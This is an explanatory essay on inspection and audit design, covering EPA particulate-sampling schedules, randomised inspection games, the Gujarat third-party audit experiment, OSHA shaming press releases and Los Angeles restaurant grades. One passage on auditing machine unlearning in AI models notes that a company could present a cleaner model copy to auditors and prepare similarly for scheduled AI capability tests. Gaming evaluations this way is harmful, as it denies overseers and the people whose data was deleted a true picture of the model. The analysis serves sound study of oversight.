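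The warnings are good evidence that some officials considered the sampling schedule, but they can't account for the gap. The daily probability of a warning rose by only about 0.1 percentage points on sampling days, so even if every extra warning cut pollution by 7%, average pollution on those days would fall by less than 0.01%. Most of the reduction must have had another cause, possibly officials asking factories to cut back, although Zou did not observe any such request. The geography is at least consistent with this explanation. Large gaps were more common in counties with a record of violations and in those with many jobs in wood-products manufacturing. Wood-products plants use only about 60% of their capacity and can presumably move work from one day to another. Power plants, which often run around the clock, have less room to do this.

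More frequent sampling seems to help a lot. Around sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result is more encouraging because the EPA tended to use the more frequent schedules in dirtier areas, where the temptation should be greater. However, Zou still detected a response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

### Days without a reading

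Sampling every day eliminates unmonitored days, but the government whose compliance is in question still runs the monitor. In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political revenge, and traffic backed up for days. A particulate monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and blamed faulty equipment. The monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed, so the overlap with the traffic jam may be a coincidence.

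Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested the monitor's longer record but did not resolve that incident. Between 2007 and 2014, Jersey City issued 21 separate pollution alerts, each based on a forecast. The monitor normally produced a reading on 88% of days. That share fell by 10 percentage points in the week centred on an alert, and by about 28 points on the day before and the day of the alert. When they shuffled the alert dates at random 5,000 times, a difference this large came up in only 1.4% of trials.

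The rules let an agency miss up to a quarter of a monitor's readings in each three-month period, and the EPA left the missing days out of the average. Suppose that over 90 days the pollution level is 12 on 70 days and 28 on the other 20. The true average is 15.6, above the limit of 15. If the agency skips five of the dirty days, out of the 22 days it is allowed to miss, it reports an average of 14.8, which is within the limit.

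Mu and colleagues applied the same test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and flagged 11.7% of them as having an unusual pattern around alerts. Chance alone would flag about 5%, so some of the patterns almost certainly have another cause, but many of the flags could be false alarms. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors, including 23 of the 86 monitors tested around Phoenix. Monitors in counties already in violation were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged.

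EPA officials suggested that the gaps may be innocent, because agencies may take monitors offline for servicing before pollution rises. This explains missing data in the days before an alert better than missing data on the alert day, when a freshly serviced monitor should be running. It also does not readily explain why the pattern is more common in counties with more to lose. Bad weather is a poor explanation too, because Mu and colleagues could not predict missing readings from weather data. The officials agreed that it was worth telling the agencies that their data looked different from everyone else's.

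One remedy is for the EPA to estimate the readings for missing days from neighbouring monitors or from models that use satellite data, instead of treating those days as average. A monitoring agency would then gain little by skipping a dirty day. By these estimates, fine particles exceeded 15 micrograms on 23% of the days that the flagged monitors missed. Neighbouring monitors could supply only 39% of the missing readings, so models would have to supply the rest.

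### Choosing the day at random

When inspection dates are published, the audited party knows when it is safe to violate. The inspector can avoid this by choosing the day at random, and von Stengel shows how much this helps when inspections are scarce. Suppose there are three days, one inspection and a party that wants to commit one violation. The party gets 1 for an undetected violation, −1 if it is caught and 0 if it complies throughout. It sees the inspector arrive, so it knows whether the inspection is still to come.

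The solution starts from the last day. If the inspector still has the inspection on day three, he uses it, and the party complies and gets 0.

Suppose the inspector still has his inspection on day two, and let *p* be the chance that he uses it that day. Violating on day two is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* to the party. Waiting is worth *p*, because the party can violate safely on day three if the inspector comes on day two, and if he doesn't, he is certain to come on day three. The two options are equal at *p* = 1/3, where the party's expected payoff is 1/3.

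On day one, violating is again worth 1 − 2*p*. Waiting is worth 1 if the inspector comes that day and 1/3 if he doesn't, so its expected value is *p* + (1 − *p*)/3. The two are equal at *p* = 1/4, where the party expects 1/2 from either. So the inspector comes on day one with probability 1/4, on day two with probability 1/3 if he hasn't already come, and otherwise on day three. The overall probabilities for the three days are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

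If the party knew the inspection date, it would violate on another day and gain 1. Randomising the date halves that gain. The party can still gain 1/2 on average, without risk, by violating only after the inspection, which happens before the last day half the time.

Announcing the random plan, unlike announcing the date, gives the party only the odds of an inspection, and the party was already responding to those. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector publicly commits to the same odds, the party complies until the inspection and violates only afterward. To see how much the inspector gains from this, suppose that the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one.

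| Inspector's policy | Party's expected payoff | Chance of a violation | Inspector's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the date | 1 | 100% | −1 |
| Randomises without commitment | 1/2 | 90% | −0.8 |
| Commits publicly to the random plan | 1/2 | 50% | −0.5 |

In general, with one inspection in *n* days and a penalty of *b* times the gain, the party can expect (*n* − 1)/(*n* + *b*) of the gain. For a six-day cycle and a penalty equal to the gain, that is 5/7, so choosing a random date within each cycle would remove less than a third of the benefit of knowing the date. A heavier penalty lowers this share, but never to zero, because the party can always count the visits.

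The inspector could instead draw separately each morning, with a one-in-three chance of a visit, so that a visit on day one would not change the chance of one on day two. With a penalty just over twice the gain, this deters violations on every day, whereas a single inspection per three-day period still leaves the party with an expected payoff of about 2/5 of the gain. However, the inspector's workload would be unpredictable, since some periods would have three visits and others none.

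Air monitoring fits this model only loosely, because one dirty reading is not an offence and only raises a long-run average. Monitoring dates are also hard to keep secret, because the staff who set up and collect the filters must know them beforehand. Zou doubts that a schedule drawn in secret at the start of the year would stay hidden from local polluters, given the signs that local governments help to coordinate the response. The staff who change the filters work for those governments or their contractors.

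### When a predictable check does better

Random checks deter violations only if they are frequent enough. In the basic inspection game, the party complies only when the chance of a check is above 20%. If the auditor can check only one day in ten and picks the day at random, the party violates every day. Announcing the day in advance at least gets the party to comply on that day.

An auditor with so few checks can do even better by announcing which days are at risk. It could give just under half of the days a slightly more than 20% chance of a check and never check the others, which would bring compliance almost half the time. With enough money to check one day in six, a similar plan would cover nearly five days in six. The EPA's calendar instead concentrated all the risk on a single day.

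On these figures, a published calendar reduces pollution more than sampling at random on one day in six, because random sampling at that rate would deter nobody. The retirement evidence supports this, since pollution on the sampling dates rose when the monitors were retired. But the EPA also samples the air to measure pollution, and a calendar that leads to cleaner air on sampling days makes the measured average too low. Random dates would give a more accurate average even if they had no effect on behaviour.

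A second argument for predictability concerns the inspector's reliability. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a long relationship in which the inspector cannot commit to inspecting. If visits are supposed to be random, nobody can tell whether the inspector skipped one or none was due. If the date is fixed, a missed visit is obvious. The agent then concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort, and the relationship breaks down. The inspector keeps to the timetable to avoid this.

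In the model's best arrangement for the inspector, the agent makes full effort and reports every lapse. While out of compliance, it pays a continuing fine and the inspector does not visit. Periodic inspections resume when the agent reports that it has recovered. This result is striking because most inspection models without commitment predict at least some cheating. It depends on the assumption that effort has delayed and lasting effects.

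Suppose skipping a month's maintenance carries a 10% chance of a fault that will still be there at the next inspection, and the fine is 20 times what the airline saves by skipping. The expected fine is then twice the saving, so the airline does the maintenance even though it knows the inspection date. Smoke is different because most of what a factory emits on an unmonitored day has gone by the time the next monitoring filter is installed, and the factory can cut its emissions for the monitored day.

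Wagner and Knoepfle find that random inspections are cheaper than scheduled ones if the inspector can commit, because a fixed date gives the agent time to recover from a lapse before anyone looks. They suggest that an inspector might gain this advantage by having one body plan the visits and another carry them out, with public records to show that the visits took place.

Predictable checks may also be worthwhile for the information they produce. Wagner and Knoepfle describe a 2020 model by Varas and colleagues in which random inspections give the best incentives, but fixed dates can be better when the public benefits from learning the result, as with aircraft safety checks. The case for a published calendar is weak for particulate pollution, because the EPA was able to bind itself to a schedule and the information it got was least reliable in the counties closest to the limit.

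### Announcing the number of tests

An auditor may also keep the dates secret and announce only how much checking it will do. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) study this approach in the case of a company that must remove a person's data from an AI model. Deleting the stored file is not enough, because the trained model still reflects it, and retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. The company can instead adjust the model to reduce the data's influence, which is called machine unlearning. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company has an incentive to unlearn less thoroughly.

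Lin and colleagues measure how incomplete a deletion is with a number ε, where 0 means complete removal. The auditor runs *m* independent tests, and a single failure leads to a fine and an order to do the deletion properly. The chance of detection is about 1 − e^(−*m*ε). Four tests catch a deletion of ε = 0.5 about 86% of the time and a more thorough one of ε = 0.1 about 33% of the time. The auditor values both fines, net of testing costs, and better deletion.

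If the auditor keeps the number of tests secret, its choice can't influence the company, so it picks the number that brings in the most money after costs. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, it runs about 4.6 tests when ε is 0.5 and 3 when ε is 1 (the model allows fractions). Sloppier deletion is easier to detect, so the auditor tests less and still catches more. For this reason, when the fine is high, a large rise in deletion requests can lead to fewer tests. Lin and colleagues think this may help explain why China has reduced some data audits, but they infer China's volume of requests from the size of its digital economy and from Europe's experience, so the comparison is only suggestive.

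The auditor always does better by its own standards when it announces the number of tests first. It could announce the number it would have chosen in secret, and the company would respond as before, so it would choose a different number only if that improved its result. This is the advantage of commitment again, but here it can reduce compliance. If the auditor puts enough weight on revenue, it announces fewer tests, the company deletes less thoroughly, and the auditor collects more in fines while spending less. In the basic game, an auditor that moves first and earns a large bounty for catches has the same incentive to test less.

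Lin and colleagues call disclosure a "win-win" because both players gained from it in their simulations, the auditor by up to 563% and the company by up to 41%. These percentages mean little, since the auditor's payoff has no natural zero and the simulations used a small model that recognises handwritten digits. The term "win-win" also leaves out the people who asked for the deletion, because in the auditing model the company gains from disclosure only when it faces fewer tests, which weakens deletion.

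The result supports announcing how many tests there will be, but it doesn't address whether to announce their dates. The dates matter even though a trained model, unlike smoke, does not clear overnight. A company that knew the date of a test could prepare a more thoroughly cleaned copy of its model for the auditor and keep using the original. Companies could prepare in similar ways for scheduled tests of what AI models can do.

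## Factory pollution audits in Gujarat: when the auditor's effort is hidden too

A published inspection date shows whether an inspector turned up, but not whether the inspector measured anything. If outsiders can't tell whether a factory keeps to its pollution limit, they also can't tell whether the auditor tested the smoke or signed the certificate without testing it. The auditor's work is then a second hidden action, in addition to the factory's compliance.

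When compliance is visible, people can tell when an auditor has issued a false certificate. For example, if an inspector certifies that a building has a fire escape and it has none, anyone in the street can see the mistake.

Where compliance is hidden, an overseer can repeat some of the auditor's checks. Suppose a proper check costs the auditor 1, the overseer repeats a fifth of the checks, and an auditor caught signing a false certificate loses 10. If every plant violates, an auditor who signs without checking expects to lose 2, so it is better to check. But a certificate signed without checking is still true if the plant happens to comply. If only one plant in five violates, the expected loss falls to 0.4 and the auditor stops checking. At least half the plants would have to violate for the expected loss to match the cost of a check.

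The overseer can do better by asking for a measurement instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. Without visiting a clean plant, an auditor can correctly guess that it passed, but will seldom guess how much soot was in its smoke. If a repeat measurement always exposes an invented figure, an auditor who invents one expects to lose 2, however many plants comply.

### Plants that chose their auditors

Gujarat is a heavily industrialised state in western India. By the mid-1990s its Pollution Control Board had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the plants with the highest pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. Auditors had to visit each plant in three seasons, sample the air and water coming out of it, and send the results to the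 plant and the Board.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. On paper, there were safeguards: an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor for false reports. In practice, the Board thought the audits too unreliable to use and gave them only a formal review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits because the Board wasn't following them up.

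Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a full set of visits and laboratory tests at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The 233 plants chosen by lottery came under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

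Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds of these "backchecks" but not the dates. In the second year their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

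Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then check audits from both systems against the same kind of independent measurement.

The legal limit for soot and dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The backchecks found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

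The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, while the backchecks were widely scattered. Bunching alone wouldn't prove fraud, since plants that clean up only as much as the law requires would produce the same pattern, but then the backchecks would have bunched there too. The backchecks also included more very clean readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor gains nothing by making a very clean plant look worse, so the most likely explanation is that some auditors wrote down a narrow pass without measuring, which hid their own lack of work as well as their clients' pollution.

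Plants may also have cleaned up for the audit, since they knew the date of the auditor's visit but not that of the backcheck, but this can explain only a small part of the discrepancy unless the new rules somehow discouraged the practice. Plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and most of the discrepancy disappeared among them.

Across all pollutants, 56% of backchecked readings at plants under the old rules met the limit, while auditors reported a compliance rate 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of soot readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

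In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the difference did not arise simply because better auditors replaced worse ones.

### Cleaner plants, but few newly compliant ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

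The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and many of them stayed over the limit.

The Board's use of penalties helps explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the plant was above ten times the limit. An honest audit made a hidden violation visible to the Board, but a plant slightly over the limit still faced little risk of these penalties.

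The emissions result is less certain than the reporting result. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings are genuine, because the plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average. The estimate is also smaller, and not statistically significant, among plants that filed an audit. About three in ten plants filed none in a given year, and under the old rules the dirtiest may have been among them.

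By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive, because they depend on uncertain estimates of the damage from pollution and include only part of the cost of reducing it.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and backchecks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The bonus for accuracy began a year later, so its effect can be partly separated. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed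 at the new year.

There is weaker evidence that backchecks had an effect of their own. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old rules, auditors who had just had a reading checked at one of these plants became more accurate at the others, presumably because they realised that backchecks were now possible there too.

The bonus seems too small to have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel and sampling cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit, but an auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost only 17,500. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would still have invented the figures. Reporting had also improved in the first year, when there was no stated penalty for inaccuracy. The auditors may have feared losing future assignments or their licences.

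Higher pay alone can't explain the result either. If extra income made auditors more honest, those who worked under both sets of rules would have become more honest under both. Higher pay may still have given them more to lose if a backcheck exposed them.

The parts probably depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip it.

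In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, and J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed price for the audit. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes national rules that took effect on 29 August 2025, and Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* lists random assignment among their provisions. Random assignment stops a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it doesn't reveal whether the auditor took the samples. The experiment offers no evidence on how well random assignment works without backchecks. Backcheckers might also eventually collude with auditors, and the two-year experiment was too short to rule that out.

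Gujarat has also equipped many plants with monitors that send live readings of soot and dust. In a later trial of 344 factories in Surat, those that joined a market in pollution permits cut emissions by 20% to 30% relative to those that did not. Both groups had these monitors, so the trial does not show the effect of live monitoring.

### Twice as many inspections

While private auditors worked under the new rules, the Board and the same researchers tested whether more government inspections would help. J-PAL's summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, describes a sample of 960 plants and a lottery that assigned 481 of them to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The Board normally chose which plants to inspect but had to allocate the extra visits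 at random.

The programme more than doubled the number of inspections, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found only a slight rise in compliance (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They suspected that the random visits were going to the wrong plants. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest.

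Suppose a lottery adds two visits a year for every plant. A very dirty plant that already gets ten visits now gets twelve, which hardly changes its chance of being caught. A plant that used to get none is now much more likely to be caught, but if it is only slightly over the limit, the Board will probably send a letter. Most of the extra visits therefore go to plants whose likely penalties are too light to change what they do.

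The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how the Board chose their targets, so Duflo and colleagues used a model fitted to the data to separate the two effects. They estimate that inspections chosen by the Board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations and depends on the model being roughly right, but the experiment itself showed that the extra visits had a weak effect.

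They also found that the Board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. When the worst polluters are far worse than the rest, even a rough idea of which plants are dirtiest can make targeting worthwhile. Honest private audits could improve the Board's information, so the audit reform may be more useful to a regulator that chooses which plants to inspect than to one that inspects at random.

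### Paying many auditors

Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012) explain in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* why a bonus for every violation found, a seemingly obvious way to make auditors look, can send a large staff of them to the wrong places.

Suppose a tax office audits firms often enough to deter cheating if they report an income below 50, and never audits them if they report 50 or more. Firms with higher incomes then report exactly 50. In the standard theory of tax auditing, this kind of policy, with the right threshold, raises the most revenue for a given budget. But auditors who follow it never find a cheater. If the office pays them for the evasion they uncover, they will audit firms that report 50, where the evasion is, and neglect the audits that keep lower reports honest. If it pays them nothing for results, they will skip the work.

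The office could base a single auditor's pay on total tax revenue, which includes the gains from deterrence. This would not work with a large staff. If 1,000 auditors share a tenth of the revenue, each receives one ten-thousandth of the revenue that their own work brings in, which is too little to justify the effort.

Di Porto and colleagues give an example in which paying auditors for each cheater caught works better than paying them in proportion to the tax evaded, even when the office cares only about the amount of tax. The example doesn't show that this is usually true.

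Data on audits by INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes, were consistent with auditors trying to catch as many cheaters as possible. In the fitted model, switching to the threshold policy would raise revenue by only about 5%, because the agency was already collecting more than 80% of the maximum. The loss from leaving decisions to individual auditors therefore seems modest, although this estimate assumes that the model describes unaudited firms.

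The Gujarat reform avoided the problem differently, by paying auditors the same bonus for an accurate report on a clean plant as for one on a dirty plant, so they had no reason to hunt for violations or invent them. It also assigned auditors to plants at random, so they couldn't move to the plants where a bonus was easiest to earn. Paying for accuracy works only if someone can repeat the measurement, so a tax office that wanted to do this would have to audit some of the same firms twice.

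### Fixed checks or professional judgement

Backchecks in Gujarat covered a fixed share of audits, chosen at random, but an overseer could instead recheck the audits that look suspicious. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares these approaches for company accounts. Before 2002, US accounting firms reviewed one another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audits of public companies.

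In the model, a firm seeks money for a project that is equally likely to be good or worthless, and always claims it is good. An auditor decides how hard to check whether the project is worthless. If the auditor approves it, an overseer acting for investors decides how much to spend on verification. If verification shows that the project is worthless, investors keep their money and the auditor pays a penalty.

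Under the "judgment regime", which represents peer review, the overseer gets a private clue about the project and then decides how thoroughly to verify it. Under the "commitment regime", which represents the new board, the overseer gets no such clue but announces the level of verification before the auditor starts work.

Suppose a bad project costs investors 8, the auditor's penalty is also 8, and uncovering a bad project with probability *x* costs either the investors or the auditor 5*x*². The table shows the equilibrium for these invented figures. The investors' loss includes the cost of verification.

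| Overseer | Bad projects the auditor catches | Chance that verification exposes one the auditor missed | Bad projects that get past both, as a share of all projects | Investors' loss per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, no clue | 15% | 37% | 27% | 2.78 |
| Commitment | 19% | 48% | 21% | 2.72 |
| Judgement, knows the truth one time in five | 18% | 45% | 23% | 2.55 |
| Judgement, always knows the truth | 32% | 80% | 7% | 1.63 |

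An overseer with no commitment and no clue about which approved projects are bad verifies little, because it expects most of them to be good. The auditor anticipates this and makes less effort. Commitment raises both verification and effort. A good clue does too, and it lets the overseer focus on verifying the projects most likely to be bad.

Gao and colleagues prove that investors prefer judgement once the clue is informative enough. With these figures, that happens when the overseer knows the truth about 5% of the time. But commitment lets fewer bad projects through until the overseer knows the truth about 27% of the time. Between those points, investors prefer judgement because it saves more on verification than it loses on bad projects. Anyone who is harmed by bad projects but doesn't pay for verification would prefer commitment in that range.

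More expensive verification favours commitment, because an overseer who decides later may not want to pay to confirm a suspicion. A heavier penalty for the auditor also favours commitment. An overseer who decides later expects the penalty to improve audits and so verifies less, which offsets some of the benefit. An overseer who commits in advance verifies more, because the heavier penalty makes the auditor respond more strongly to the threat of verification.

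The model assumes that the overseer shares the investors' interests, which is favorable to peer review. Real peer reviewers are other accounting firms, which may go easy on a firm that could later review them. Gao and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They also describe the evidence as mixed on whether the new board did better than peer review.

Judgement and random selection both had some success in Gujarat. The Board used its judgement well in choosing plants because it had some idea of which ones were dirtiest. At the start, nobody had comparable information about which auditors were inventing their readings, so random backchecks at a fixed rate made sense. After a year, the accuracy scores from those backchecks could provide that information. An overseer could then check the least accurate auditors more often, while keeping enough random checks on the others to stop them from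 relying on a good record.

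## Workplace and restaurant violations made public

Gujarat's auditors sent their results to the plant and the Pollution Control Board, and a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from the Board. If an authority publishes what its inspectors find, workers can also respond by quitting or demanding higher pay, and customers can go elsewhere. Two American programmes tested this, and the evidence that publicity worked is stronger for workplace safety than for restaurant hygiene.

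### A press release about the plant next door

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in more than half of US states. In 2016, OSHA and the agencies that cover the other states made about 75,000 inspections across 8 million workplaces, a rate of about one inspection per workplace every century.

In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. Each release named the employer and described the violations, and OSHA sent it to local newspapers and trade publications.

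*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cut-off to measure the effect of publicity on other employers. Workplaces with heavy penalties differ from those with light ones, but a plant with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA is more likely to publicise the larger penalty. Johnson therefore compared the neighbours of plants just above the cut-off with those of plants just below it. OSHA had not announced the cut-off, so employers were unlikely to aim for a penalty below it, and there was no sign of penalties bunching just below it.

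The regional offices followed the rule loosely. In Johnson's main sample, crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Crossing it also led to inspectors finding 0.40 fewer violations per inspection over the next three years at facilities in the same industry within 5 kilometres. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, which is about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73% from the average of 2.3. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could be as small as a fifth. Within 50 kilometres, violations fell by about 30%.

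Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to reduce violations as much as one press release does. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* reports the main inputs to this calculation. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspected about 311 facilities in the same industry within 50 kilometres and found 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same facility by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30/48 gives 194, close to Johnson's figure.

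This calculation includes the press release's effect on neighbours, but for an inspection it includes only the effect on the facility inspected. If ordinary inspections also deter neighbours, 210 is too high. The figure also depends on how it is calculated, since Johnson's 2017 draft put it at "at least 40". And OSHA can't replace inspections with publicity, because without inspections it would have nothing to publicise.

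Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety to credit a press release with improving it. Comparing employers just above and just below the cut-off answers much of this objection, because other influences should be similar in both groups. Foulke also pointed out that an employer with 100 minor violations and a $5,000 penalty would get no press release, however badly it ran its plant. The Trump administration ended the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

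### Who can act on the news

The effect depended on where the plant was. In counties with an above-average share of unionised workplaces, Johnson found about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection within 10 kilometres of a publicised plant. He found no change in the other counties and no improvement in "right-to-work" states, whose laws weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay union fees.

Johnson argues that workers with bargaining power can use the news to demand safer conditions or more pay. Few managers ever meet an inspector, so they may also have learned from the press releases that OSHA was active, but that should have improved safety where unions were weak too. Heavily unionised areas differ from others in other ways as well, so the comparison supports his explanation but doesn't prove it.

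The basic inspection game can produce the same pattern. In that game, deterring a violation takes a 20% chance of a check, but a 10% chance is enough if publicity raises a caught party's loss from 8 to 18. An agency that checks 15% of the time would then deter violations only where someone responds to the news. Publicity works as a sanction when the people who hear about a violation can withhold something the violator wants, and the same condition applies to publication duties on AI developers.

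Buyers can withhold their business. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

Publicizing violations can also prompt workers to report unsafe conditions. In a preliminary draft, *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied 554 OSHA press releases and more than a million tips about unsafe workplaces. After a release, tips about other facilities in the same industry and county rose by about 15%. The increase was concentrated in states with strong unions and in cases that the news media covered, and it disappeared after about six months.

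The extra tips led OSHA to inspect more often, so publicity can make employers more likely to be inspected as well as worse off if they are caught. But Heese and Leonelli estimate that each press release produced only about 0.4 extra inspections and fewer than one extra tip. If Johnson's estimate is right, most of the effect he found must have come from employers who acted before anyone complained.

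### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Unlike OSHA, which publicised only the worst cases, Los Angeles County graded every restaurant it inspected, starting in January 1998. Restaurants displayed a card showing an A, B or C, although some cities in the county took longer to make this compulsory. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen by about 5%. They also found that a restaurant's revenue had not varied with its hygiene score before the cards, but that an A now raised it by about 5%. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 20% relative to the rest of California.

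Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since introduced restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the public debates it identified about adopting grades, and then re-examined the evidence for that fall.

They got the same result using the original years, 1995 to 1999. But they also collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and decades of reports of confirmed illness. These showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before grading began. The main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Northern California largely escaped the outbreak, so illness there could not fall nearly as much.

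Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak and no restaurant grades.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but they estimated a fall in hospital admissions about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

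Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title. They stand by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They report a pronounced fall compared with the centre and north of the state, but acknowledge that the fall is not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The Southern California comparison deserves the most weight because those counties had the same outbreak.

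Orange County's illness rate had started falling by 1996, and in 1998 it fell twice as fast as the rate in Los Angeles. Grading in Los Angeles might have improved restaurants in Orange County too, which would hide its effect in this comparison, but that is unlikely to explain these declines. The 20% figure is therefore not good evidence that grades prevent illness.

The reanalysis also doesn't show that grades are useless. Hospitals in Los Angeles admitted only about 213 people a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, so a few outbreaks can make up much of the total. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues concluded that even better-designed comparisons could miss a substantial effect.

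### Pressure on the grader

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the rise in inspection scores or the change in customers' behaviour. But the illness figures also mattered for interpreting the scores, which can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more generous. Telling these apart requires a measure that inspectors don't control, and the hospital data had seemed to provide one.

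Inspectors elsewhere also show signs of generosity. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho analysed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found uniform grade inflation in San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947. In New York, inspectors graded so differently that grades were an unreliable guide to hygiene.

Because customers respond to grades, restaurants have a reason to press inspectors for better ones. If an A raises revenue by 5%, a restaurant with annual sales of $500,000 takes in another $25,000 a year. The inspector gains nothing by refusing to raise a borderline score, and may face an argument for doing so.

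Grade inflation makes an A less informative, but a B can still hurt a restaurant. Suppose that half of all restaurants are clean and that every clean one gets an A. If inspectors also give an A to nine in ten of the dirty ones, a restaurant with an A has a 53% chance of being clean, barely more than the 50% a diner would assume without a grade card. But a diner who sees a B knows that the kitchen is dirty, so a restaurant near the borderline has a lot to lose from getting one.

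*Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants with a warning were also less likely to receive a second one, perhaps because they cleaned up or because inspectors became reluctant to mark them down again.

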